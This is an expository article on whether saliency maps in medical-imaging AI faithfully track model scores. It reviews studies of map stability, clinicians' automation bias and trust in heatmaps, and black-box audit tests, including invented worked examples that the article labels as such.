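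Adding noise doesn't move anything in the image, so it allows a fairer comparison, and Grad-CAM is still the most stable method by a wide margin. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that its 7 by 7 grid absorbs small local changes, though they did not test this. If they are right, the coarse grid that keeps the map stable can also make it fail to reflect a change in the score. The study doesn't measure that risk.

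Integrated gradients do worse than their overall score suggests. Their rank measure averaged 0.60 across all the changes on ImageNet. Because 0.5 means no relation on this scale, that corresponds to an ordinary rank correlation of only about 0.2. The method's original pixel ranking was mostly lost, even though the network's prediction had not changed.

Some of the movement may be legitimate, because the top answer can stay the same while its probability falls from 0.9 to 0.3, and a map that tracks the score should then change. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar acknowledge that a stricter filter would also limit the change in confidence. Randomness within the methods causes some of the movement too. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, point out that most explanation methods have random components, so their values can vary even when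 the image stays the same. LIME is one of these methods, which may explain part of its low score. All these figures come from open models and everyday photographs, and nobody has run the same test on a vendor tool.

### Training networks for steadier maps

If high curvature lets a map change, training a network to have less curvature should make its map change less. In the noise experiment on CIFAR-10, Dombrowski and colleagues compared ordinary networks with networks trained in three ways that reduce curvature: keeping the weights small, replacing ReLU with softplus, and penalising curvature directly. Maps from the networks trained to have less curvature changed less, and combining all three methods worked best.

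Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, started with adversarial training, which teaches a network to give consistent answers by training it on images altered to mislead it. They then added a block that blurs the network's feature maps at an early stage. Both steps made the saliency maps change less under random noise. They also measured relative output stability (ROS), from *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022), which relates the change in the map to the change in the model's output, with lower values being better. The table gives ROS for the input gradient, followed by the network's accuracy on unaltered images.

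| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Adversarial training with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clothing (Fashion-MNIST) | 11.03 / 89.9% | 13.12 / 79.9% | 11.77 / 80.3% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 2.33 / 90.9% | 2.55 / 80.5% | 2.54 / 80.8% |
| Larger photographs (ImageNette) | 2.74 / 96.3% | 2.88 / 70.8% | 2.77 / 66.6% |

Adversarial training made ROS worse on all three collections. Blurring recovered some of the loss, but ROS was still slightly worse than with ordinary training. Two other kinds of blurring beat ordinary training on ImageNette, with values of 2.52 and 2.55. Accuracy fell sharply in every case, and a medical product whose accuracy dropped from 96.3% to 66.6% would be useless no matter how steady its maps were.

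The rise in ROS doesn't necessarily mean the maps moved more, because ROS divides the change in the map by the change in the output, and adversarial training also makes the output steadier. In a simplified example, a map that changes by 0.10 while the logit changes by 0.05 has a ratio of 2. If training reduces these changes to 0.06 and 0.02, the map is steadier but the ratio rises to 3.

Bhusal and colleagues also asked 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision to rate their trust in input gradient maps of clothing and CIFAR-10 images on a scale from 1 to 5. Average trust rose from 2.02 for the ordinary networks to 3.08 with adversarial training and 3.14 with added blurring. The ordinary networks' maps had the best ROS but received the lowest ratings, and the students found many of them too noisy.

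Smoothing the network only when computing the map avoids the loss of accuracy. In 2019, Dombrowski and colleagues replaced ReLU with softplus to compute the map but kept the original network for the prediction. The maps became more robust, but strictly speaking they explain a smoothed copy of the network rather than the network that produced the score.

A map that stays stable when the image changes can also be wrong. Jiao and colleagues note that a network may give the same answer after a flip but rely on different evidence, such as the background instead of the object. A faithful map should then change even though the score hasn't. The researchers therefore trained the network itself to rely on matching regions before and after a flip or rotation. They found those regions by testing how parts of the image affected the output rather than by using Grad-CAM. On a 100-category version of ImageNet,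 map stability rose from 0.14 to 0.27 and accuracy fell by only 0.28 percentage points. The area under the deletion-test curve shrank by 62.2%, so the regions highlighted by the new maps influenced the score more.

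## Can clinicians tell when a map does not reflect the model?

A saliency map that does not track the model's score would do less harm if clinicians could tell. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026) interviewed 11 radiologists and 10 AI experts in Thailand about software for chest X-rays. The radiologists, who had all used such software daily for four years, considered the heatmap and the confidence level for each finding its most essential features. One said that the heatmap boosts his confidence "because I can see what it saw". An AI expert similarly described the heatmap as showing what the AI is looking at.

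This is a claim about the model, but the radiologists' routine doesn't test it. Several described reading the film first, forming a preliminary diagnosis, looking at the AI's output and then returning to the film. If the AI flags the area that already worried them, one radiologist said, "then we're done". If it flags another area, they look there again. They compare the map with their own reading, without necessarily using the score. One radiologist said she was mainly interested in the heatmap and only a little in the confidence level. An AI expert came closer to describing decoupling when he warned that a confidence score doesn't guarantee that the heatmap is in the right place.

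The radiologists' display preferences could make it harder to notice when a map does not track the model's prediction. One was annoyed by software that produced a separate heatmap for every tiny finding. A combined map is tidier but harder to match to any one score. The interviewers showed no common example, so participants were recalling different products, and their accounts of their routine may differ from what they do.

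### Marked areas speed up agreement

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, defines automation bias as the tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding contradictory information. Its clearest estimate comes from *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

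A heatmap could weaken this bias by giving readers something to check, or strengthen it by making wrong advice more convincing. *Care to Explain?* (Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024) compared two kinds of explanation for advice on chest X-rays. A "local" explanation drew a box around the suspicious area, while a "global" one showed similar images from earlier cases. The study's 220 physicians, 132 of them radiologists, each read eight cases. They looked at the X-ray alone before seeing the advice, which came from a simulated AI and was correct three-quarters of the time. The accuracy figures come from RSNA's press release, *Incorrect AI Advice Influences Diagnostic Decisions* (2024).

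| AI advice | Physicians' accuracy with a box | Physicians' accuracy with similar cases |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Incorrect | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The boxes helped when the advice was correct. When it was wrong, most physicians got the diagnosis wrong with either type of explanation, and the small difference between the two could easily be chance. The team also measured "simple trust", roughly how quickly a physician sided with or against the advice. It was higher with boxes (regression coefficient 1.32, adjusted p-value 0.048, just below the usual threshold of 0.05), even when the advice was wrong. Prinster and colleagues add that the type of explanation affected physicians even when they weren't aware of it, so asking users whether a map influences them may not reveal much.

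In this experiment, the researchers made the boxes more precise when the displayed confidence was high (80% to 94%) than when it was low (65% to 79%), which built a form of tracking into their simulated tool. Because the boxes and the displayed confidence always changed together, the results can't show whether a physician would notice if they didn't. The study also had no condition without an explanation, so it compares boxes with similar cases and not with a diagnosis shown alone.

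Marks can also draw attention away from the rest of an image. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports a study from July 2026 in which readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, fell from 71% to 39% when the AI missed the cancer. Readers fixed their eyes on those images less often and for shorter periods. A decoupled map that leaves the diseased area blank could have the same effect, although the study did not test decoupling.

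### A good explanation for a wrong answer

*Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested real saliency maps with 85 doctors and medical students who had training in reading chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 images, 20 in each of four conditions: the AI's advice alone, advice with a Grad-CAM map, advice with a written explanation, and advice with both. The advice named one finding, such as pneumonia, and was correct 70% of the time. Participants rated the finding as "not present", "maybe present" or "definitely present".

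Written explanations led participants to rely too much on the AI. Adding a saliency map to the text reduced this effect, and the combination was the most useful of the three types of explanation. A map can therefore act as a check on a persuasive sentence. Whether it helped in a particular case depended on how correct the explanation was. Three radiologists had rated this on a scale from 1 to 7, according to how much of the information was clinically right. The team's four examples show what happened when the quality of the explanation and the quality of the advice did or did not agree:

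| AI advice | Poorly rated explanation | Highly rated explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Atelectasis: participants spotted the error more often than with the advice alone | Alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the air sacs): the explanation misled participants into agreeing |
| Correct | Aspiration (inhaled material in the lungs): accuracy was lower than without an explanation | Pneumonia: accuracy was high |

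An explanation can be largely correct even when the advice is wrong, as when a map marks a real abnormality that the model has misnamed. Participants apparently treated a good explanation as a sign of good advice and a bad one as a warning. That is sensible if wrong advice tends to come with bad explanations, but this may not hold for a vendor tool. If a separate network draws the map, as some product designs allow, the map may be excellent on the very images where the classifier fails. Users would then often be in the position of the participants who accepted the alveolar haemorrhage.

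Kayser and colleagues distinguish an explanation's correctness from its faithfulness to the model, but they did not vary faithfulness. Every saliency map came from the same classifier by the same method, although participants believed they were using four different models. The experiment therefore shows how people react to maps that look right or wrong to a radiologist, but not whether they can recognise a map unrelated to the model's score.

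### When heatmaps halved the errors

The best evidence that heatmaps can protect readers comes from a 2026 simulation led by Filippo Pesapane at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: unaided, with AI advice, and with AI advice plus Grad-CAM heatmaps. The investigators secretly changed 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category on a scale like BI-RADS, which radiologists use to rate how suspicious a breast image looks.

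The study measured two kinds of error on the 60 altered cases. Automation bias meant following the wrong advice when it appeared before the radiologist had made a decision. Anchoring bias meant abandoning a correct first reading after seeing the wrong advice.

| | AI advice alone | AI advice with heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Automation bias | 65 of 180 (36.1%) | 32 of 180 (17.8%) |
| Anchoring bias | 61 of 180 (33.9%) | 31 of 180 (17.2%) |

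The effect is smaller after statistical adjustment, with an odds ratio for automation bias of 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.71), compared with about 0.38 from the counts alone. The least experienced readers improved most, with automation bias falling from 41.7% to 20.0%. But there were only two readers at each level of experience, and even the most experienced still made a biased decision in about one in six altered cases.

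The altered cases come close to a test of decoupling. The investigators changed the displayed recommendation but presumably left the Grad-CAM map as the model had produced it. If so, the map was generated for a different answer from the one on the screen. Readers who saw the map followed the wrong answer half as often, but they may have done so without noticing a mismatch. The map could have drawn their attention to the lesion and helped them rate it correctly themselves. Maps for neighbouring categories may also look almost the same, leaving no visible mismatch to notice.

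The order of the sessions also weakens the result. The heatmap session came last, after the radiologists had read every mammogram twice, so practice may explain part of the improvement. The investigators present the study as a controlled demonstration, not an estimate of how often bias occurs in screening.

### A heatmap that came from no model

*The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023) found no such protection. A senior radiologist, not a model, drew the study's heatmaps by hand, colouring in red the areas of each mammogram most likely to count as pathological. The researchers also invented the AI suggestions, one for each breast in 15 mammogram cases, and made 8 of the 30 deliberately wrong. They told the 92 participating radiologists that a real AI was supporting them.

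The software hid the hand-drawn heatmap until participants clicked a button, which they did in 83% of the cases where it was available. They paid far less attention to a bar chart of numerical attributes that supposedly explained the AI's suggestion, opening it for more than two seconds in only 9% of cases. The most common sequence, at 52%, was to open the heatmap first and then the suggestion. Radiologists who do this can't be using the map to understand the suggestion, because it is still hidden. They are using the map as a guide to where to look, and a human drawing works well for that purpose.

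The radiologists' ratings were correct 78% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 28% of the time when it was wrong. Errors did not differ significantly among radiologists who had no explanation, the heatmap, or both the heatmap and the bar chart. However, the study could have missed a moderate benefit because only three of its seven groups were in this comparison. If the 92 radiologists were divided equally, each group had about 13 people.

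The experiment establishes that an overlay can look enough like a model's explanation for radiologists to consult it routinely, even when there is no model. It was not a fair test of whether radiologists can detect a fake, because nobody asked them to look for one, 71% had never used such software before, and the drawings marked plausible places.

In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, Gaube and colleagues (2023) showed physicians expert-verified advice on chest X-rays, with or without markings on the image, and labelled it as coming from either an AI or an experienced radiologist. The advice was always correct, so the benefit in the title was not shown for wrong advice or for maps that don't fit the advice.

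### What disagreement with a map can reveal

Clinicians do not accept every map. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, showed X-rays of hands, arms and shoulders to 12 British radiographers with extra training in writing diagnostic reports. Each examined 18 cases, first without help, then with Grad-CAM heatmaps, and finally with the AI's verdict of normal or abnormal. When they thought an image was abnormal, they said how well the heatmap matched the areas they had identified. In 144 judgements, they fully agreed with the heatmap 32 times (22.2%), partially agreed 46 times (31.9%) and disagreed 66 times (45.8%). Yet the group's consensus matched the AI's verdict on 26 of 30 examinations.

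The radiographers could clearly tell when a map missed what they had seen, but not why. The classifier may have recognised the fracture while Grad-CAM marked the wrong place, or the map may have been faithful and the classifier may have reached the right answer by relying on something irrelevant. In the first case the map deserves less trust, and in the second the classifier does. The radiographers also saw the heatmap before the verdict, which came without a probability, so they had no score to compare the heatmap with.

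Their trust was more strongly correlated with their agreement with the map than with their agreement with the verdict (rank correlations of 0.515 and 0.309 in magnitude). *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2024) reports a much weaker link, 0.087, between trust and the overlap of the clinician's reasons with the AI's on images where both gave the same diagnosis. That study compared lists of visual characteristics, not just places on an image, so its figure isn't directly comparable with the 0.515. But if trust depends even partly on agreement, clinicians will trust a map less when it accurately shows the model relying on the wrong feature, and more when it highlights the place they expect, even if it doesn't track the model's prediction. The two radiologists in the Hyderabad audit also judged maps by their own standards.

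Some evidence suggests that judging a map by its position is worthwhile. Thijssen, Dehghani and colleagues (2025), in *The Association Between Heatmap Position and the Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence*, ran four algorithms on 2,133 images of 376 large-bowel polyps. The algorithms classified each polyp as benign or premalignant, and Grad-CAM produced the heatmaps. With all four, the diagnosis was more likely to be correct when more of the heatmap lay on the polyp. The odds ratio for each additional percentage point ranged from 1.013 to 1.039. For an algorithm that is right 70% of the time, ten more points would correspond to an accuracy of about 73% at the low end of that range and 77% at the high end.

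An endoscopist could treat a heatmap that falls mostly outside the polyp as a rough warning. Thijssen and colleagues suggest repositioning the endoscope and taking another image when this happens, although they did not test whether that helps. The other measure of position gave mixed results. When the heatmap left more of the polyp uncovered, the best algorithm was more often correct and another was less often correct. The best algorithm was right on only 79.3% of images. About 93% of the polyps in the collection were premalignant, so calling every polyp premalignant would probably have done better.

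Image quality could also explain the association, whether or not the heatmap reflects the model's reasoning. In a sharp, well-centred image, the polyp is easier both to classify and to cover with a heatmap. A map from a separate network could show the same pattern, because poor images would impair both networks. The study therefore supports using heatmap position as a clue to whether the prediction is correct, but not to whether the map tracks the prediction.

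### Why one image is not enough

A map that lands on the disease is only weak evidence that it came from the classifier. Qiu's success rates were 53.3% for Grad-CAM and 50.4% for a map made without the classifier. If a radiologist initially thinks a product is equally likely to use either kind of map, seeing the map land on the disease raises the probability that it came from the classifier from 50% to roughly 51.4%, and seeing it miss lowers the probability to roughly 48.5%. After 100 patients, the radiologist would expect about 53 hits from Grad-CAM and 50 from the other map, a difference smaller than ordinary chance variation.

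A clinician may still notice something odd, such as strong colours next to a score of 0.02 or a hot spot outside the body. Neither proves that the map fails to track the prediction, since the colours may come from rescaling and the model may really rely on the odd spot. With long experience, clinicians can learn which findings their software often gets wrong, as the Thai radiologists said they had, because they can check its findings against the film. But they can't tell from the film whether the map would have changed if the score had.

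*Examining explainable artificial intelligence in TNM staging with PET-CT* (2026), a study of software that grades how far a cancer has spread, found a similar limit. With one type of explanation, radiologists could catch local errors by checking individual lesions, but they could not assess the logic of the overall classification. They became more confident in the AI when this explanation matched their own observations.

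So clinicians can judge whether a map agrees with their own reading, but a single image gives them little basis for judging whether the map follows the score. The second claim is an inference, because none of these experiments showed readers the same image and score with a genuine map and then with an unrelated one, and asked which map came from the model. Zhang and colleagues tested whether radiologists could spot altered radiographs, not unfaithful maps. Pesapane, Rotili and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, found only 14 eligible studies of explanation methods for mammograms and report that reader-centred testing is still uncommon.

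## How can a buyer or auditor detect decoupling from outside?

A hospital that can submit its own images to a product and read back the scores and maps can run five tests without seeing the model's internals. None of them needs a radiologist to mark anything. The table lists them in a sensible order, with the most demanding last.

| Test | What goes in | What comes out | What failure looks like |
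|---|---|---|---|
| Alter and correlate | Each image and an altered copy | The correlation between changes in the score and changes in the map | A correlation near 0, or no higher than an edge detector's |
| Cover the highlighted area | A copy with the map's hottest area hidden, and copies with random areas of the same size hidden | The average fall in score for each | The two falls are about equal |
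| Swap the maps | Copies with the area from another patient's map, or from the average map, hidden | Two more average falls | The patient's own map does no better |
| Compare findings | An image with two findings in different places | A map for each finding | Nearly identical maps |
| Build an occlusion map | Many copies, each with one small patch hidden | An independent map, and the fall when its hottest area is hidden | The independent map lowers the score far more than the vendor's |

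Almost all the evidence on how such tests perform comes from open models. Apart from Zhang and colleagues' work on the vendor's prototype, we don't know how commercial products would do on them.

### Getting usable numbers

Many products return the map as colours overlaid on the radiograph. If the vendor documents its colour scale, the auditor can convert the colours back to numbers. If the product also rescales every map, those numbers show only relative strength within a map, so the covering tests should use the ranking of areas within each map. Submitting some images twice shows how much the score and the map vary when the input is the same.

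The covering tests also need images on which the model gives the finding a fairly high score, because a score of 0.03 has no room to fall. A score very close to 1 is a problem too, because it may barely change even as the image is deleted. In *When Explanations Lie: Stress-Testing Saliency Maps Before Clinical Deployment*, a 2026 tutorial for the medical imaging conference MICCAI that shares only its main title with the paper by Sixt and colleagues, a small pneumonia classifier gave one X-ray a probability of 0.9999997. Deleting the image bit by bit in the order of its Grad-CAM map hardly changed that probability, and the area under the deletion curve was 0.997.

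The logit can change a lot while the probability barely changes. A probability of 0.9999997 corresponds to a logit of about 14.9, and halving that logit only lowers the probability to 0.9994. An auditor can recover the logit from the score $s$ as $\ln(s/(1-s))$, but only if the product reports enough decimal places. If the product rounds to whole percentages, it's better to leave out images with scores this close to 1.

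### Alter the images and correlate the changes

The auditor makes one altered copy of each of 200 radiographs, for instance by adding noise or lowering the contrast, and submits both versions. The prediction-saliency correlation (PSC) is the correlation, across the 200 pairs, between the change in score and the change in saliency map. Some alterations should change the score a lot and others hardly at all, because the PSC means little if the scores barely change.

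A different set of 200 patients would give a slightly different correlation. The usual approximation for the standard error of a correlation $r$ from $n$ independent pairs is

$$\mathrm{SE}(r) \approx \frac{1-r^2}{\sqrt{n-1}}$$

With $n$ = 200 and $r$ = 0.25, the standard error is 0.94/14.1, or about 0.07. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.12 to 0.38, so the true correlation is almost certainly above 0, but it is still weak. Each quantity accounts for only $r^2$ = 0.0625, or about 6%, of the variance in the other. Using a straight line to predict the change in the map from the change in the score would give a typical error only 3% smaller than guessing the average change every time.

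Making five altered copies of each image produces 1,000 pairs, but copies of the same patient's image tend to give similar results, so the standard error is larger than the 0.03 that 1,000 independent pairs would give.

A positive correlation can also arise when the map doesn't use the model at all. Heavier noise usually changes both the score and the picture more, so a map that merely traced the picture's edges would change most on the images where the score changed most, and could get a respectable PSC. The auditor can limit this effect by keeping the strength of the alteration constant, and can measure what remains by running an edge detector on the same pairs. If the edge detector reaches a PSC of 0.21, a vendor's 0.25 is poor evidence that the map follows the score.

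### Cover what the map highlights

For the covering test, the auditor hides the highest-ranked tenth of the image, submits it again and records the fall in score

$$\Delta = s(x) - s(x_{\setminus R})$$

where $x$ is the image and $x_{\setminus R}$ is the same image with area $R$ hidden. The fall means little until the auditor has hidden an equally large random area for comparison, because any cover may disturb the model.

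The random area should have the same shape as the highlighted one and lie inside the body. Scattered random pixels are an unfair comparison because they damage fine detail across the whole image, while a single blob removes only one place. An area in the black margin is unfair in the other direction, since hiding it usually doesn't affect the prediction. Averaging over about ten random positions per image keeps one unusual placement from deciding the result.

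Hiding a tenth of the image is one point on a deletion curve. The full deletion test continues until everything is gone. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred image and adds the highest-ranked parts first. If $x_{\setminus f}$ is the image without its highest-ranked fraction $f$ and $x_f$ is the image with only that fraction, the areas under the two curves are

$$\mathrm{Del} = \int_0^1 s(x_{\setminus f})\,df, \qquad \mathrm{Ins} = \int_0^1 s(x_f)\,df$$

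A good ranking gives a small deletion area and a large insertion area. Suppose the model's score starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 as an auditor removes successive quarters of the image in the map's order. Joining the points with straight lines gives a deletion area of 0.25. If a random order gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 instead, its area is 0.55. The 0.25 is good only compared with the 0.55, because a model whose score collapses after any damage would give every map a small area.

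### Swap the maps between patients

A map can beat random areas simply by marking where the disease usually occurs. To check for this, the auditor hides, in this patient's image, the area marked by the map of another patient with the same finding, and then the area marked by the average of all the maps. Both are null baselines because they look like the vendor's maps but contain nothing that the model computed for this patient.

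If masking the area marked by the patient's own map lowers the model's score by 0.20, and masking the areas marked by other patients' maps lowers it by only 0.08, the patient's map carries information specific to that image. If the drop is also 0.20 with other patients' maps, the patient's map is no more informative than one fixed picture per finding. The test works only if the finding's location varies between images. Every good map of an enlarged heart marks the middle of the chest, so swapping maps changes little. Findings such as nodules are more informative because they can occur almost anywhere in the lungs.

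### Compare the maps for different findings

For this test, the auditor needs images with two findings that the model scores highly and that lie in different places. Comparing the two maps costs no extra queries if the product returns a map for each finding. Hiding the area from each map and recording both scores makes the result easier to interpret. In this invented example, a patient has a nodule near the top of the left lung and an effusion at the base of the right:

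| Area hidden | Fall in nodule score | Fall in effusion score |
|---|---|---|
| Tool A, map for the nodule | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Tool A, map for the effusion | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Tool B, map for the nodule | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Tool B, map for the effusion | 0.11 | 0.15 |

Each of tool A's maps mainly affects its own score. Tool B's two maps have almost the same effect on both scores, so they probably mark almost the same area, regardless of how they are labeled. Similar maps are not a failure when the findings occur in the same place, as consolidation and pneumonia often do. An auditor can't run this test on a product that shows only a single combined map, and should record that as a gap rather than a pass.

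### Build an occlusion map

The remaining test uses an occlusion map, which the auditor can make without the vendor's help. In *Using Occlusion-Based Saliency Maps to Explain an Artificial Intelligence Tool*, Gandomkar, Khong and colleagues (2022) made such maps for a model that scores lung CT scans for cancer. They hid blocks of 4 by 4 by 4 points, so a scan of 128 by 128 by 128 points yields a map of 32 by 32 by 32 and takes 32,768 runs of the model. They call the computing burden one of the method's main drawbacks and considered the method feasible because they had only 20 cases.

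*Black-Box Saliency Map Generation Using Bayesian Optimisation* (Mokuwe, Burke and Bosman, 2020) reduces the number of queries to about 200 per image, for use on third-party tools. After each query, a statistical model predicts how far the score would fall if the software hid other, untried places with windows of various sizes, and how uncertain each prediction is. The software then hides the most promising place. On 500 everyday photographs, the maps put about as much of their colour on the labelled object as gradient methods did. But the smallest window was 50 pixels wide, which on a chest X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels would hide a small nodule along with a good part of the lung.

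The MICCAI tutorial shows that an occlusion map can reveal a classifier's reliance on a marker when Grad-CAM does not. It trained a classifier on small chest X-rays of children, after adding a bright square to the top left corner if the child had pneumonia and to the bottom right corner if not. The classifier got every marked test image right but only 67.1% of the unmarked ones, so it had learned to use the squares. On one pneumonia image, the occlusion map put practically all of its importance on the square, while integrated gradients put 57% there and Grad-CAM 2%. Greying out both corners lowered the predicted probability of pneumonia from 1.0 to 0.40. An auditor with query access could have discovered this reliance on the squares, which the Grad-CAM map alone would have hidden. The tutorial shows only one image, but the correct answer is known because the squares were added deliberately.

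An occlusion map shows where the model is sensitive but not what it is responding to there. Gandomkar and colleagues showed their maps to 36 radiologists, who agreed on what was marked, such as a nodule or a vessel, for only 5 of 41 areas.

### An invented audit of 200 images

Suppose a hospital runs all five tests on 200 chest X-rays with pleural effusion, each with a score between 0.6 and 0.95. Every cover hides a tenth of the image.

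| Area hidden | Average fall in score |
|---|---|
| Vendor's map | 0.04 |
| Random areas of the same shape | 0.05 |
| Another patient's vendor map | 0.04 |
| Average of all the vendor's maps | 0.05 |
| The auditor's occlusion map | 0.30 |

The PSC is 0.25, compared with 0.21 for an edge detector on the same images. On the 40 radiographs that also show a nodule, the maps for the two findings have an average correlation of 0.93.

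The vendor's map does slightly worse than random areas, but the difference of 0.01 could be chance. If the difference varies between images with a standard deviation of 0.10, its standard error is 0.10/√200, or 0.007. The 95% confidence interval for the vendor's advantage over random areas then runs from about −0.024 to 0.004, and even the upper end is almost no advantage. The swapped and average maps do as well as the patient's own map.

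Without the occlusion map's result of 0.30, the vendor could explain these small falls by saying that effusion is visible in many places and the model tolerates the loss of any tenth of the image. The 0.30 shows that some tenth matters a great deal, so the small falls indicate that the vendor's map usually doesn't mark it.

Requiring the vendor to reach 0.30 would be unfair, though, because the auditor chose the patches that lowered the score when hidden, and then measured success by hiding them again in the same way. The auditor can remove some of this advantage by building the occlusion map with grey patches and scoring it with blurred ones. If the score still falls by around 0.25, the conclusion holds.

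If the occlusion map had lowered the score by only 0.06, the audit would have been too weak to count against any vendor. If the vendor's map and the swapped maps had both reached 0.25, the tool would be marking the right place for a typical patient without explaining this patient's score. A PSC of 0.25 and a fall of 0.28 under the vendor's map would suggest that the map marks the important area correctly but keeps marking it after the score has changed, like the input gradient in the first four-patch example.

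The whole audit takes 44,200 queries, or about 12 hours at one query per second, if the auditor uses ten random positions and ten swapped maps per image. The occlusion maps account for 39,200 of those queries, with 196 patches on each image. RISE with 4,000 masks per image would need 800,000 queries, which would take more than nine days at the same rate. A hospital that pays per image may have to limit the occlusion maps to 30 or 40 patients.

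### When the filling decides the ranking

The auditor has to fill the hidden area with something, and the choice can change the result. In *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) developed an audit procedure for industrial products and tried it on images showing which chips on a semiconductor wafer are defective. They trained four networks to recognise eight defect patterns and a ninth class, "none". They made Grad-CAM maps for three of them. For the fourth, a transformer called ViT-Tiny, they used Attention Rollout, which multiplies the attention from all layers together to estimate how much each piece of the image contributes.

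The table gives the area under the deletion curve for 198 images per network, where smaller is better. The team replaced deleted pixels with a blurred version of the same area in the blur column and with zeros in the other columns.

| Network and its map | Zeros | Blur | Random pixels, zeros | RISE map, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Tiny, Attention Rollout | 0.221 | 0.693 | 0.480 | 0.093 |
| Swin-Tiny, Grad-CAM | 0.440 | 0.700 | 0.475 | 0.096 |
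| ResNet18, Grad-CAM | 0.486 | 0.559 | 0.498 | 0.091 |
| DenseNet121, Grad-CAM | 0.544 | 0.681 | 0.508 | 0.130 |

With zeros as the filling, ViT-Tiny's map is by far the best of the networks' own maps. With blur, it drops to third and ResNet18's comes first. Jia and colleagues suggest that zeros remove a defect completely, because zero is the background value on a wafer, while blur leaves traces of a compact cluster of defects. They conclude that a ranking depends on the combination of model, explanation method and filling, and that an audit should always state the filling. They don't report a random baseline for blur, so the blur results show that the order changed but not whether any map did better than chance.

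Grad-CAM's results on ResNet18 and DenseNet121 are indistinguishable from those in the random column, where pixels were deleted at random. Hiding the highest-ranked tenth of the pixels lowered ResNet18's probability by only 0.05 on average, close to the vendor's result in the invented audit. In the examples shown, ResNet18's map had nearly the same blob in the upper left corner of every wafer, whatever the defect. Swapping maps between wafers would reveal this at once. Yet both networks had a balanced accuracy (the average share of correct answers per class) of about 90%.

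These wafer images are only 64 by 64 pixels, so the Grad-CAM maps are very coarse. On Swin-Tiny, the raw map has just 2 by 2 cells. A 7 by 7 map of a chest X-ray may not give equally bad results.

RISE did best on all four networks, partly because it sets areas of the image to zero, as the test does. It did much worse on a second collection, photographs of 15 kinds of industrial objects and materials. For ResNet18, RISE had a deletion area of 0.886, compared with 0.413 for Grad-CAM, and finer masks barely helped. An auditor's own map can therefore be worse than the vendor's. Before using it to judge the vendor's map, the auditor has to check that hiding the area it marks as most important lowers the model's score.

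### Checking maps where the model is wrong

An outsider who has the correct diagnoses can also examine the maps for cases the model gets wrong. In *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026) propose such an audit before a hospital starts using a model. They used 15,000 images from VinDr-CXR, a public collection in which several radiologists drew boxes around 14 findings, and kept the boxes on which at least two of three readers agreed. They made 1,528 integrated gradients maps for three open networks.

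Even when the prediction was correct, the maps overlapped only modestly with the boxes. The highest value for precision-mass, which measures how much of a map's importance lies inside the boxes, was 0.153. When a network named the wrong finding, its maps concentrated more importance on real abnormalities than expected under an analytic null, a baseline calculated from a formula rather than from another set of maps. The pooled difference was 9.8% (p = 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁶). A map that highlights real disease can therefore accompany a wrong diagnosis.

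The team also divided missed findings into "attentive" misses, where the map highlighted the finding, and "blind" misses, where it didn't. For the transformer Swin-B, 51.4% of misses were attentive, including every missed case of cardiomegaly. Since even a fixed box can find an enlarged heart, the cardiomegaly result may reflect anatomy more than the network, which is a good reason to add swapped maps to an audit of errors.

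Zain and colleagues had the networks' weights, so they could also run a randomisation test. The correlation between the maps before and after randomisation was 0.512 for DenseNet-121, which they count as a marginal failure, 0.263 for ConvNeXtV2-Tiny and −0.164 for Swin-B. The maps for all three networks came from integrated gradients, so a buyer can't assume that a method that passed on one model will pass on the vendor's.

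The benchmark covers a single dataset, and its results leave out pneumothorax, consolidation and atelectasis because the team explained only each network's top prediction. Consolidation and atelectasis are among the four findings on which Zhang and colleagues tested the vendor's prototype. Zain and colleagues describe their results as a warning signal, not as evidence that any of the models is ready for use.

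### What a bad result leaves open

All the covering tests use images unlike anything in the training data, and on radiographs the cover may resemble a disease. Air looks black on an X-ray and fluid looks pale, so a black patch at the edge of the lung might raise a pneumothorax score, and a grey patch in the middle of the lung might look like consolidation. Covering random areas with the same filling controls for part of this effect, but not for a cover that resembles disease only in certain places. Using at least two fillings helps, because if the vendor's map fails with both black and blur, the filling is unlikely to be the cause.

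A product may also reject the altered image, or a preliminary step such as finding the lungs may fail and change the score for reasons unrelated to the classifier. The auditor should check the displayed lung outline, if there is one, and count rejected images separately.

Confirming a failure doesn't reveal its cause. The drops of 0.04 and 0.05 in the hypothetical audit could come from a saliency method that ignores the class, a map made from an older version of the model, or a smoothing step that moved the hot spot. The vendor could fix either of the last two in an afternoon, but the first would require a different method.

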